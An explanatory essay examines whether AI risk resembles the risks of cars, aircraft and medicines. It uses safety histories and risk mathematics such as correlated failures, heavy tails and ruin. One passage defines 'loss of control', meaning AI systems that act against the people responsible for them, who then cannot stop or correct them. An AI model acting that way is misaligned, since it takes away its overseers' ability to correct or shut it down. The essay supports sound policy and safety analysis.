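# AI risk compared with car accidents, aviation crashes and faulty drugs

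## What is claimed when AI is compared to cars, aircraft and medicines?

People who debate the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to cars, aircraft and medicines. These technologies are useful but kill people when badly designed or used, and testing, regulation and experience have made them much safer than they were in their early decades. People use the comparison to argue about how much harm AI could do and whether a regulator should approve AI models before release, but they do not all draw the same conclusion from it.

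A prominent example is the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He likens AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and thinks no other analogy fits better, "at least at the current stage of the exponential". (The exponential is his term for the rapid growth in AI's abilities as developers use more computing power.) His reasons are that modern economies depend on these technologies and that the technologies can kill large numbers of people "if designed or operated poorly". He concludes that the United States should model its regulation of AI on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

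Amodei also says the comparison may stop working, "perhaps relatively soon", if the most powerful systems come to look less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials. They would then threaten humanity, he says, and no longer "just" public safety. Governments might need harsher rules than the ones he now proposes. He advises against writing those rules yet, because he thinks laws drafted in 2023 or 2024, when the form of the risks was still unclear, would probably have missed the worst of them.

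Others use the comparison for purposes of their own. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate in physics, wants AI developers to face an approval process like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, points to cars and airplanes to predict that engineers will make AI safe by gradual improvement. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, used medicines in May 2026 to describe an order under study, which would let new models out once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President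 Trump, turns the comparison against regulation: he warns of "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

### Three separate claims

Someone who says that AI is like cars, aircraft and medicines may mean any of three things.

The forecast claim is that AI will become safe in the way cars, aircraft and medicines did. LeCun has put it most plainly. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that making AI safe will happen "as with every new technology" and will be "a process of iterative refinement".

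The policy claim is that governments should regulate AI as they regulate cars, aircraft and medicines. This is vague unless its proponent names a method, because the three industries are regulated differently. Hassett's remark about medicines implies proof of safety before release. Sacks's remark about the DMV evokes queues and paperwork. Kahn, answering Sacks, defends driver licensing and periodic vehicle inspections, which apply to a product's use after it is sold.

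The scale claim is that the worst harm from AI is of the same order as the worst harm from cars, aircraft or medicines. An airliner crash can kill several hundred people, so someone who makes this claim does not expect AI to kill a large part of humanity. Amodei accepts something close to this claim for present models but thinks it may be false for later ones.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another, as Hinton does. He accepts the policy claim, at least for medicines. Yet Digital Journal (2026) reported him telling a conference in Geneva that it was unclear whether humanity could coexist with superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). A faulty painkiller raises no such doubt, so Hinton rejects the scale claim, and he clearly does not take the forecast claim for granted either. LeCun's position is nearly the opposite. He makes the forecast claim but, according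 to CoinGeek, has likened regulating AI now to regulating jet airlines in the 1920s.

Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the others. If a drug-style trial worked well on AI models, that would support the policy claim but would not show how bad an undetected fault could be. A long run of small, correctable AI accidents would support the forecast claim, but a government would still not know which agency to copy.

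### Hazard, risk and the ways AI can do harm

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a car at speed or a drug that damages the liver. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Exposure is how many people come into contact with a hazard, how often and for how long. A poison is equally hazardous in a locked cabinet or a kitchen cupboard, but the risk is far lower in the locked cabinet because hardly anyone comes into contact with it. Some safety measures reduce exposure, such as a barrier that separates people on a footpath from traffic. Others reduce the severity of harm, such as a seat belt, which protects its wearer in a crash but doesn't slow the car.

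The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm:

expected deaths per year = chance of the event in a year × deaths if it happens

Expected deaths per year are useful for comparing everyday dangers, but they can hide the size of the worst event, which is what the scale claim is about. Suppose one hazard has a one-in-ten chance each year of killing 100 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million. Both come to ten expected deaths a year, so a low annual average cannot establish the scale claim. Similarly, cars kill far more people in a year than airliners do, although no ordinary car crash kills as many people as the loss of a full airliner.

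"AI" also needs narrowing down. The word covers spam filters, driver-assistance software and the large models behind chatbots, and a comparison that suits one of these may not suit another. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about biology. The models that count as frontier change as developers release stronger ones. When Amodei wrote his essay, his leading example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he credits with having "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". His proposed rules would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so his comparison with aircraft covers only frontier models.

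Frontier models can do harm through plain error, as when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, which resembles a defect in any other product. They can also do harm through misuse or loss of control. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to break into a computer network or develop a biological weapon. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them. A model that deletes the wrong files has malfunctioned, but its operators have not lost control of it if they can still shut it down and repair the fault. Amodei regards the cyber risks as already present. He believes biological risks may soon follow, and that serious "AI autonomy risks", his term for dangers from systems acting on their own, may come not long after.

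Amodei's phrase about technologies that kill when "designed or operated poorly" describes plain error well but misuse less well, since an attacker may operate a model with great skill. Loss of control could start with poor design, but once control is lost, nobody is operating the system the way a pilot operates an aircraft.

### What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak

Amodei argues from analogy when he reasons that frontier models are like airplanes and "therefore" need an agency like the FAA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of such an argument. A familiar case and a new case share certain known features, the familiar case has a further feature, and one infers that the new case has this feature too, or one like it. In Amodei's argument, the familiar case is cars, aircraft and medicines, and the new case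 is frontier models. Both are economically important and can kill people, and he infers that frontier models also need a regulator with power over release.

As the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy*, the cases being compared must share a system of relations, such as the relation between a maker, a product and the people the product may injure. They need not look alike, so the physical differences between software and an aircraft are not an objection to comparing them.

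Even a good argument from analogy does not make its conclusion certain. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects. The analogy gave him a good reason to test the drug, but it took tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people to show that he was right and that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

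Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences does not work as a way to grade such arguments, because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but a planet can have all of them and be lifeless. Some similarities count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Mars today is also freezing, but cold makes life harder. Mars was probably a better home for microbes 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer and less like Antarctica.

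The strength of an analogy depends on whether the shared features produce the inferred one. The philosopher Mary Hesse required in 1966 that the features be causally related. Her rule is slightly too strict, because it would exclude Benjamin Franklin's prediction in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning. He reasoned that lightning agreed with laboratory electricity in twelve other respects, but he knew of no cause linking those twelve to the thirteenth. Paul Bartha's 2010 account allows for such cases. It requires a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the inferred one in the familiar case, and reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it.

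Court decisions show how this works when the inferred feature is a duty rather than a fact, as in the policy claim. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, because the maker could foresee that carelessness would injure someone and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the duty to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to fall. Another refused to apply it in the case of a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about its defects. A lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts treated the lift like the ginger beer because the reason for the rule applied to both.

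By this standard, the features that Amodei lists support each claim to a different degree. Frontier models are economically important and potentially lethal, which is a fair reason for governments to take an interest in them and to that extent supports the policy claim. It does not show that the FAA's methods would succeed. Aircraft certification is worth having because tests before release reveal a good deal about how an aircraft will perform in service, and an AI regulator would need similarly informative tests.

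The deaths in a car crash are limited by the number of people in and around the car, rather than by the car's economic importance or capacity to kill, so these features do not support the scale claim. Anyone defending that claim by analogy has to find something in AI that limits deaths in the same way. Amodei does not attempt this, and his remark about nuclear materials suggests that he would not expect such a limit to last.

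The forecast claim depends on how earlier technologies became safer. LeCun's phrase "every new technology" suggests that being a technology is enough to support the forecast, which is the kind of broad resemblance that misled Reid. If cars, aircraft and medicines all became safer for the same reason, together they support the forecast more strongly than any one of them could. If each became safer for a different reason, AI would have to share the right features with at least one of them. Whether the comparison meets Bartha's first condition therefore depends on what people did to make these products safer, and which properties of the products allowed it to work.

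## How did cars, aircraft and medicines become safer?

Much of the improvement in the safety of cars, aircraft and medicines came after products killed people, investigators found out why, and makers or governments changed the products or the rules for using them. The process took weeks in some cases and years in others, and in one famous case the first correction did not work.

### Cars

In 1925, 18 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. By 1997 the rate was 1.7, according to *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a short history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) projects a rate of 1.10 and 36,640 deaths for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). Almost as many people, 36,399, died in 1960, according to the Bureau of Transportation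 Statistics' *Motor Vehicle Safety Data*, but Americans drove more than four times as far in 2025.

Deaths per mile show how dangerous driving is, but not how many people it kills. The death rate per head of population has improved much less. The broadcaster PBS notes that it was almost exactly the same in 1997 as in 1921. The rate per mile has also risen at times, going from 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again. The latest figure, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, though the rate is usually higher in the second half of the year.

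For decades, American safety campaigns concentrated on drivers' mistakes. The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked this approach in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that manufacturers were selling cars whose design caused needless crashes and injuries. He opened with the rear-engined Chevrolet Corvair. In a sharp turn, the rear wheels of the 1960–63 models could tuck under the body, and the driver might lose control or roll over. General Motors had left out a front anti-roll bar that would have reduced the danger. It corrected the car before the book came out, making the bar standard on the 1964 model and redesigning the rear suspension for 1965. The company hired private detectives to follow Nader, and its president had to apologise to him at a Senate hearing in March 1966.

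Later that year Congress passed two laws that let the federal government set safety standards for vehicles and roads, and created the agency that became NHTSA. Its first director, the physician William Haddon, studied crashes the way an epidemiologist studies a disease. He considered the person, the vehicle and the road, each before, during and after the crash, which gave him nine categories in which to look for remedies. A drink-driving law acts on the person before the crash. During the crash, an energy-absorbing steering wheel acts on the vehicle, and a signpost that breaks away when hit acts on the road. Many of these measures protect people even when a driver makes a mistake.

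Seat belts show why someone has to check whether a correction works. Carmakers had been fitting belts since the 1960s, but only about 11% of Americans wore them in 1981. States began requiring people to wear them in 1984, and 68% of Americans did so by 1997. Some states let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while others required another offence first. The CDC history reports that the stricter laws worked better, and that death rates fell by between 13% and 46% after states adopted them.

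The 1966 laws' contribution to the long decline is harder to estimate. Deaths per mile had already fallen by about 70% between 1925 and 1960, before any federal vehicle standards, and they fell by about 70% again between 1965 and 1999. Better roads, more experienced drivers and better emergency care probably explain much of both declines. However, the rate began to rise in the early 1960s, then turned down again within a few years of the new laws. At the 1965 rate, about 143,000 people would have died on American roads in 1999, instead of 41,611.

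The evidence against the Corvair turned out to be weak. NHTSA tests published in 1972 found that the 1960–63 models were no more prone to loss of control or rollover than comparable contemporary cars. Nader rejected the finding. His broader argument about design did not depend on the Corvair, but his disputed claims about the car had helped to pass a useful law.

WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) estimates that 1.16 million people died on the roads worldwide in 2025. The 21% is the fall in deaths per head since 2011; the number of deaths fell by only 9%, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*. The Global Burden of Disease study has a higher total of 1.34 million for 2023, according to Adhiambo (2026), in *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*. Deaths fell by 36% in WHO's European region but rose by 17% in its African region. The remedies have been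 public knowledge for half a century, but they need money, enforcement and well-built roads. Low- and middle-income countries have about 60% of the world's vehicles and 92% of its road deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026).

### Aircraft

Arnold Barnett, a specialist in air safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures the risk of flying in deaths per passenger boarding, because this tells someone holding a boarding pass what the odds of dying are. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives his worldwide figures:

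| Period | One passenger death for every |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

The risk of death per airline boarding has roughly halved every ten years. Barnett credits collision-avoidance equipment, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA, though his study did not test these explanations. The gains are also uneven, and in 2018–2022 the risk per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the weakest safety records as in the safest group. Annual death totals fluctuate because they depend on a handful of crashes. The airline association IATA (2026) counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, up from 244 in 2024, although there were fewer accidents.

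Two disasters of the 1950s show why safety improved. In May 1952 the British-built de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It cruised at around 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the day, so its cabin had to withstand an unusually large pressure difference between inside and outside. In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people aboard, and an Indian court of inquiry blamed the weather. In January 1954 another broke up in good weather and fell into the sea off Elba, killing 35.

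The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights at once. Engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the British airworthiness regulator listed every cause they could imagine, from engine fire to cracks in the wing, and modified the aircraft to guard against each. They thought fire was the most likely cause. They did not suspect the cabin structure because a test section had survived about 18,000 pressurisations, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The government's advisory Air Safety Board acknowledged that nobody had found the cause but advised the minister that "everything humanly possible" had been done. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March. On 8 April one broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard. This time the minister withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

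The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would do little damage, whereas a cabin filled with air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence. The test aircraft had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service, and it withstood the equivalent of another 1,830 before its skin tore open at the corner of a window. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads gradually crack a part that could easily bear any one of them. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. The test result showed searchers where to look for the missing part of the Elba cabin, and the piece they recovered had the marks of fatigue.

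De Havilland's fatigue test made the Comet's cabin seem more durable than it was. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that the company had first pressurised the test section to twice its normal load to prove its strength. This stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The company then ran the fatigue test on the same section. Passenger aircraft never underwent the double load, so their windows cracked far sooner. A 1956 British rule required fatigue tests to use a cabin that had not been through strength tests. The rest of the industry also learned from the Comet's failure how pressurised cabins wear out.

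The danger of mid-air collisions was known before the Grand Canyon accident. On 30 June 1956 two airliners from Los Angeles hit each other at 21,000 feet, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were outside controlled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. About 18 minutes earlier, a controller in Salt Lake City had received position reports showing both flights at the same height and due to cross the same line at the same minute. The rules did not require him to warn them, and he did not. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* lists earlier warnings, including 80 mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 to 1955, though none was between two large airliners. A committee had recommended new navigation equipment in 1948, but budget cuts and disputes between civil and military aviation delayed it.

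President Eisenhower signed the law creating the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the FAA, on 23 August 1958, more than two years after the crash. According to *Air Law*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, it took two more collisions between military and civilian aircraft that year to persuade Congress to act. The new agency could manage civil and military traffic together.

### Medicines

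Medicines have no long-term safety statistic like deaths per mile for cars or deaths per boarding for aircraft, so the argument that they became safer relies on particular disasters and the rules that followed them.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, which the law did not require it to test. It began shipping the mixture in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison and issued a public warning. Almost all of the 239 inspectors and chemists in the FDA's field force searched for the remaining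 supply, according to Ballentine (1981) in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 105 people, many of them children with sore throats, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*.

A stronger drug law had already been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history of the episode. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. The law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they could sell it if the agency did not object within a set period.

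Thalidomide tested that law. The German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It damaged the developing limbs and organs of the fetus. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the firm that he suspected the drug, and it was withdrawn in West Germany within two weeks. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of babies born with severe abnormalities at more than 10,000. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the American applicant for better safety evidence. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit consent before selling it. This completed the American form of approval regulation, in which a company may sell a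 product only after a regulator has accepted evidence from required tests.

Approval did not prevent the harm from Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in May 1999. In a trial published in 2000, heart attacks were about four times as common among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. A later trial ruled out that explanation by comparing Vioxx with a dummy pill. It found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A 2007 law gave the FDA power to order further safety studies of drugs already on the market.

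### The sequence and the conditions it needs

These histories follow the same sequence. People use a product, it fails visibly, investigators find the cause, someone corrects it, and further use or testing shows whether the correction works. Skipping a step can be fatal. In early 1954, engineers modified the Comet without finding the cause of an earlier crash, and the crash near Naples showed that they had missed it.

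Someone must survive to notice the failure and act on it. Everyone aboard the three Comets died, but the witnesses on Elba, the navy, the engineers and the government were unharmed. After their patients died, the doctors in Tulsa could telegraph for help.

The product must also stay the same long enough for people to study it. Investigators could learn about the Comet that crashed near Elba by testing another Comet because de Havilland had built both to the same drawings. De Havilland's own test section was no longer representative after the company overloaded it, and it lasted more than ten times as long as the aircraft that crashed.

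Tracing harm to its source was laborious even in the simple case of the elixir. Inspectors went through 20,000 sales slips at one establishment, and some prescriptions identified the patient only as "Mrs. Jackson (no address)". With thalidomide, the injury appeared months after the dose, and in the baby rather than the mother who took it. Lenz could connect the limb defects to the drug partly because they were normally very rare. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug. Only a comparison of large groups could reveal the extra heart attacks.

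Finally, someone needs the authority to withdraw the product. The British minister could ground every Comet by withdrawing one certificate. In 1937, however, the FDA had no power to seize a medicine just because it was poisonous. It could act against Massengill's "elixir" only on the technicality that an elixir should contain alcohol and the product had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no legal authority to ensure its recovery.

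### The harm done before correction

| Case | Harm before correction | Time taken | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvair | No agreed figure | About four years, to the 1964 model | Federal vehicle and road standards, 1966 |
| Comet | 56 deaths, or 99 with Calcutta | 23 months from first passenger flight to final grounding | Fatigue tests on unused cabins, 1956 |
| Grand Canyon | 128 deaths | 26 months from collision to law | Federal Aviation Agency, 1958 |
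| Elixir sulfanilamide | 105 deaths | About six weeks from first shipment to warning | Evidence of safety before sale, 1938 |
| Thalidomide | More than 10,000 babies | Four years on sale in West Germany | Proof of effectiveness and explicit approval, 1962 |
| Vioxx | An estimated 88,000–140,000 US cases of serious heart disease | Five years and four months on sale | FDA power to order studies after approval, 2007 |

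The medicines at the bottom of the table harmed far more people than the aircraft did, although a crash is much more dramatic. A rough formula explains why:

people harmed = people exposed each month × extra chance of harm per person × months until correction

About 350 people took the elixir and nearly a third of them died, so doctors noticed within weeks. Around 20 million Americans took Vioxx. Even by Graham's higher estimate, it gave serious heart disease to fewer than one in a hundred of them, but so many people took it for so long that the total was very large. A product whose harm is small, delayed or ordinary-looking can therefore do more damage before it is corrected than one that kills quickly.

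Safety reforms sometimes came late even when the danger was known. Medical journals had reported that diethylene glycol was toxic before Massengill used it, and aviation officials knew that the skies were crowded. In both cases the necessary reform was already under discussion, but Congress did not pass it until many people had died.

A correction in one country does not necessarily protect people in another. In 2022, 85 years after the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings in the United States, about 70 children died in The Gambia after taking imported cough syrups that contained the same chemical, diethylene glycol.

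## What keeps some hazards bounded and lets others threaten civilisation?

Cars, aircraft and medicines are bounded hazards. The number of people exposed to one unit or product limits the worst single event. Massengill's elixir could poison only the people who drank it, and a falling Comet airliner could kill only the people aboard or underneath. People can also stop the failures and correct them. A civilisational hazard could, in a single occurrence, kill a large part of humanity or permanently destroy its ability to recover or govern itself. Under the scale claim, AI is a bounded hazard, so whether the claim is true depends on what keeps a hazard bounded.

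### Separate failures and shared failures

If a million machines each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person in a given year, they will kill 100 people a year on average. How much the deaths in a particular year differ from that average depends on whether the failures are independent, meaning that one machine's failure does not change the chance that another fails.

With independent failures, good and bad luck largely cancel out. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results scatter around their average, is

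√(1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 9,999/10,000) ≈ 10

There are between about 90 and 110 deaths in two years out of three. A year with 150 or more would occur roughly once in half a million years.

Now suppose all the machines share a hidden defect, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something sets it off in all of them. The average is still 100 deaths a year, but in 9,999 years out of 10,000 nobody dies, and in the remaining year a million people do. This is a common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they share a defect or trigger. An inspector with perfect records for the past 50 years would have a 99.5% chance of finding no deaths in them.

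Most products lie between these extremes. If ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two machines, running from 0 for independent failures to 1 for machines that always fail together, then for n machines that each fail with probability p:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With a million machines, even a correlation of 0.01 between failures raises the standard deviation of yearly deaths from 10 to about 1,000. Adding machines makes the yearly total steadier, relative to its average, only when failures are close to independent.

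Road deaths are close to the bounded end of the scale. Taleb, Read and colleagues point out in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that a pedestrian who steps out at the wrong moment does not cause other pedestrians to do the same. Other people may even take more care after hearing of the accident.

All Comet airliners shared a defect, as did all Vioxx pills. But the Comet cabins cracked at different times, so the British government could ground the rest of the fleet before it failed. A shared defect is most dangerous when a shared trigger sets it off everywhere at once, because the first failure then comes too late to warn anyone of the others.

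### Harm that spreads

When one cause makes many machines fail, the number of machines in use limits the damage, but harm that spreads can begin with a single case and has no such limit at the start.

Suppose each case of a disease causes R further cases on average. One case leads to R cases in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the expected total, including the original case, is

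1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 cases when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. When R is close to 1, a small rise in R therefore makes the outbreak much larger.

When R is above 1, the rounds grow and the formula no longer applies. If R is 2 and nothing slows the disease, the 33rd round alone would contain 8.6 billion cases, more than the number of people alive. An outbreak can still die out by luck while it is small. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives the chance of this as 1/Rⁿ for an outbreak that starts with n cases. At an R of 2, that is one half for a single case but only about 3% for five. Larger outbreaks slow down because fewer people remain to be infected, people keep their distance, and health authorities step in. If those efforts fail, the outbreak may continue until there is no one left it can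 reach.

A history of small outbreaks is weak evidence that the next will be small. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated an animal disease that repeatedly infects people while mutating towards easier human transmission. In one version, R, the average number of people each case infects, stayed at 0.1 or below until the final mutation raised it to 2. In an example run, the disease entered the human population 6,173 times before it took off, and only 0.16% of the earlier outbreaks had involved more than two people. In another version, R passed through 0.9 on the way, which produced larger outbreaks that died out on their own and gave health officials some warning.

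### Losses with a heavy tail

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large events become rare. Human body weight has a thin tail. Taleb and colleagues note that nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so one person barely changes the total weight of a crowd. Wealth has a heavy tail, and one billionaire can own more than everybody else in a stadium combined. When losses have a heavy tail, one event can cause greater losses than all the others combined.

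Interdependence is a common cause of heavy tails. Separate shocks tend to cancel out, but connected ones can reinforce each other, as bank failures did in 2008. Economic data had been so stable since the 1980s that the period became known as "the great moderation". Taleb and colleagues argue that this data misled people who relied on it, because banks were becoming more dependent on one another.

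A power law is a common mathematical model of a heavy tail. In its simplest form, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest loss counted and α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 2, an event ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. With an exponent of 1, it is only ten times as rare, so its greater size exactly makes up for its rarity.

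The table shows how much events of each size add to the average number of deaths per event, assuming the smallest event kills one person.

| Deaths in the event | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.018 | 2.3 | 21.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.0018 | 2.3 | 68.4 |
| All sizes, without limit | 2 | No finite total | No finite total |

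With an exponent of 2, each tenfold range adds less to the average than the one before, and the average settles at 2 deaths. With an exponent of 1, every tenfold range adds another 2.3 deaths, however far the table continues, so a power law with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) calls these distributions "extremely heavy-tailed".

Death tolls can't be infinite, since no event can kill more people than there are. But when they follow a power law with a tail exponent below 2, averages calculated from past events are unreliable. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) explains that when the exponent is below 1, the calculated average tends to keep rising as people collect more data. Between 1 and 2, a true average exists, but estimates of it vary widely. Past averages are usually too low, because a short record probably doesn't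 include the rare event that would dominate a longer one. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists wars among the events whose sizes follow a power law with no finite mean.

Epidemics may also be among the hazards that could threaten civilisation. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) analysed 2,500 years of epidemics and concluded that the death tolls were extremely heavy-tailed, with an implied tail exponent of about 0.62. They warn against comparing deaths from infectious disease with deaths from car accidents, which are thin-tailed, and regard the risk from pandemics as very large but finite.

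Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found them compatible with a power law, but also with distributions whose tails eventually become thinner. There have been too few very large epidemics to decide between these models. This weakens the claim about an infinite mean, but it doesn't make the average of past epidemics a safe guide to the next.

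Nuclear power shows that losses can have a heavy tail and still have an upper limit. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) compiled 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and found that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage in dollars. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared recorded losses with the predictions of probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the ways a plant's parts can fail. The assessment predicted a thin tail, but the recorded losses followed a power law. Fukushima was still a regional disaster. A heavy tail makes the size of the next accident hard to predict, but it doesn't show that a reactor accident could destroy civilisation.

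### Losses that nobody can recover from

A gambler who loses all his money can't win it back, because he has nothing left to bet. Insurers and mathematicians call this ruin. If the chance of ruin is p each year, then

chance of ruin within n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 1% yearly risk adds up to about 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. Someone who judges each year separately may accept the risk every time and never notice the total.

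Ruin also makes averages misleading. Suppose a civilisation's wealth grows by 5% a year, but each year it has a 1% chance of total destruction. The average wealth of a vast number of such civilisations grows by nearly 4% a year, which makes the risk seem worth taking. But after 500 years, more than 99% of them have been destroyed, and a few immensely rich survivors hold all the wealth. Humanity has only one civilisation, and no later gain could make up for its destruction.

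### How researchers have drawn the line

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by scope (whether they affect one person, a local group or all of humanity) and intensity (whether the victims can endure them). He treats probability separately. Car theft is personal and endurable. A fatal car crash is personal and "terminal", which means the outcome kills people or irreversibly cripples their lives. Genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. A risk that is both global and terminal is an existential risk, which would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

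In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom extended the scale to include harm to later generations. An existential risk now had to be "crushing" in severity and affect all, or almost all, future generations. He also named three kinds of existential catastrophe besides early extinction: humanity might stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good condition and then ruin its prospects.

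Bostrom's threshold for an existential risk is higher than the one for a civilisational hazard. A plague that killed half of humanity would be a civilisational hazard, but not an existential one if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

Taleb and colleagues classify risks by whether the harm stays local or is systemic, spreading through connections until it affects the whole system, and by whether the losses have a thin or a heavy tail. They consider ordinary risk management and cost-benefit analysis suitable unless the harm is systemic and the tail is heavy. In that case, they recommend the precautionary principle, which requires the people proposing an activity to show that it is safe before they proceed. They discuss thalidomide and Vioxx as examples of how badly experts can misjudge a product, but regard most such failures as local.

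*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes three conditions for a global catastrophe. First, a threat must disrupt a critical system, one that people need to survive in their present numbers, such as the food supply. Second, the disruption must spread around the world. A crop failure confined to one region falls far short of a global catastrophe. Third, people must fail to prevent the disruption or limit its effects. If people could not deflect a large asteroid, for example, its impact would spread dust through the atmosphere and deprive crops of the sunlight they need.

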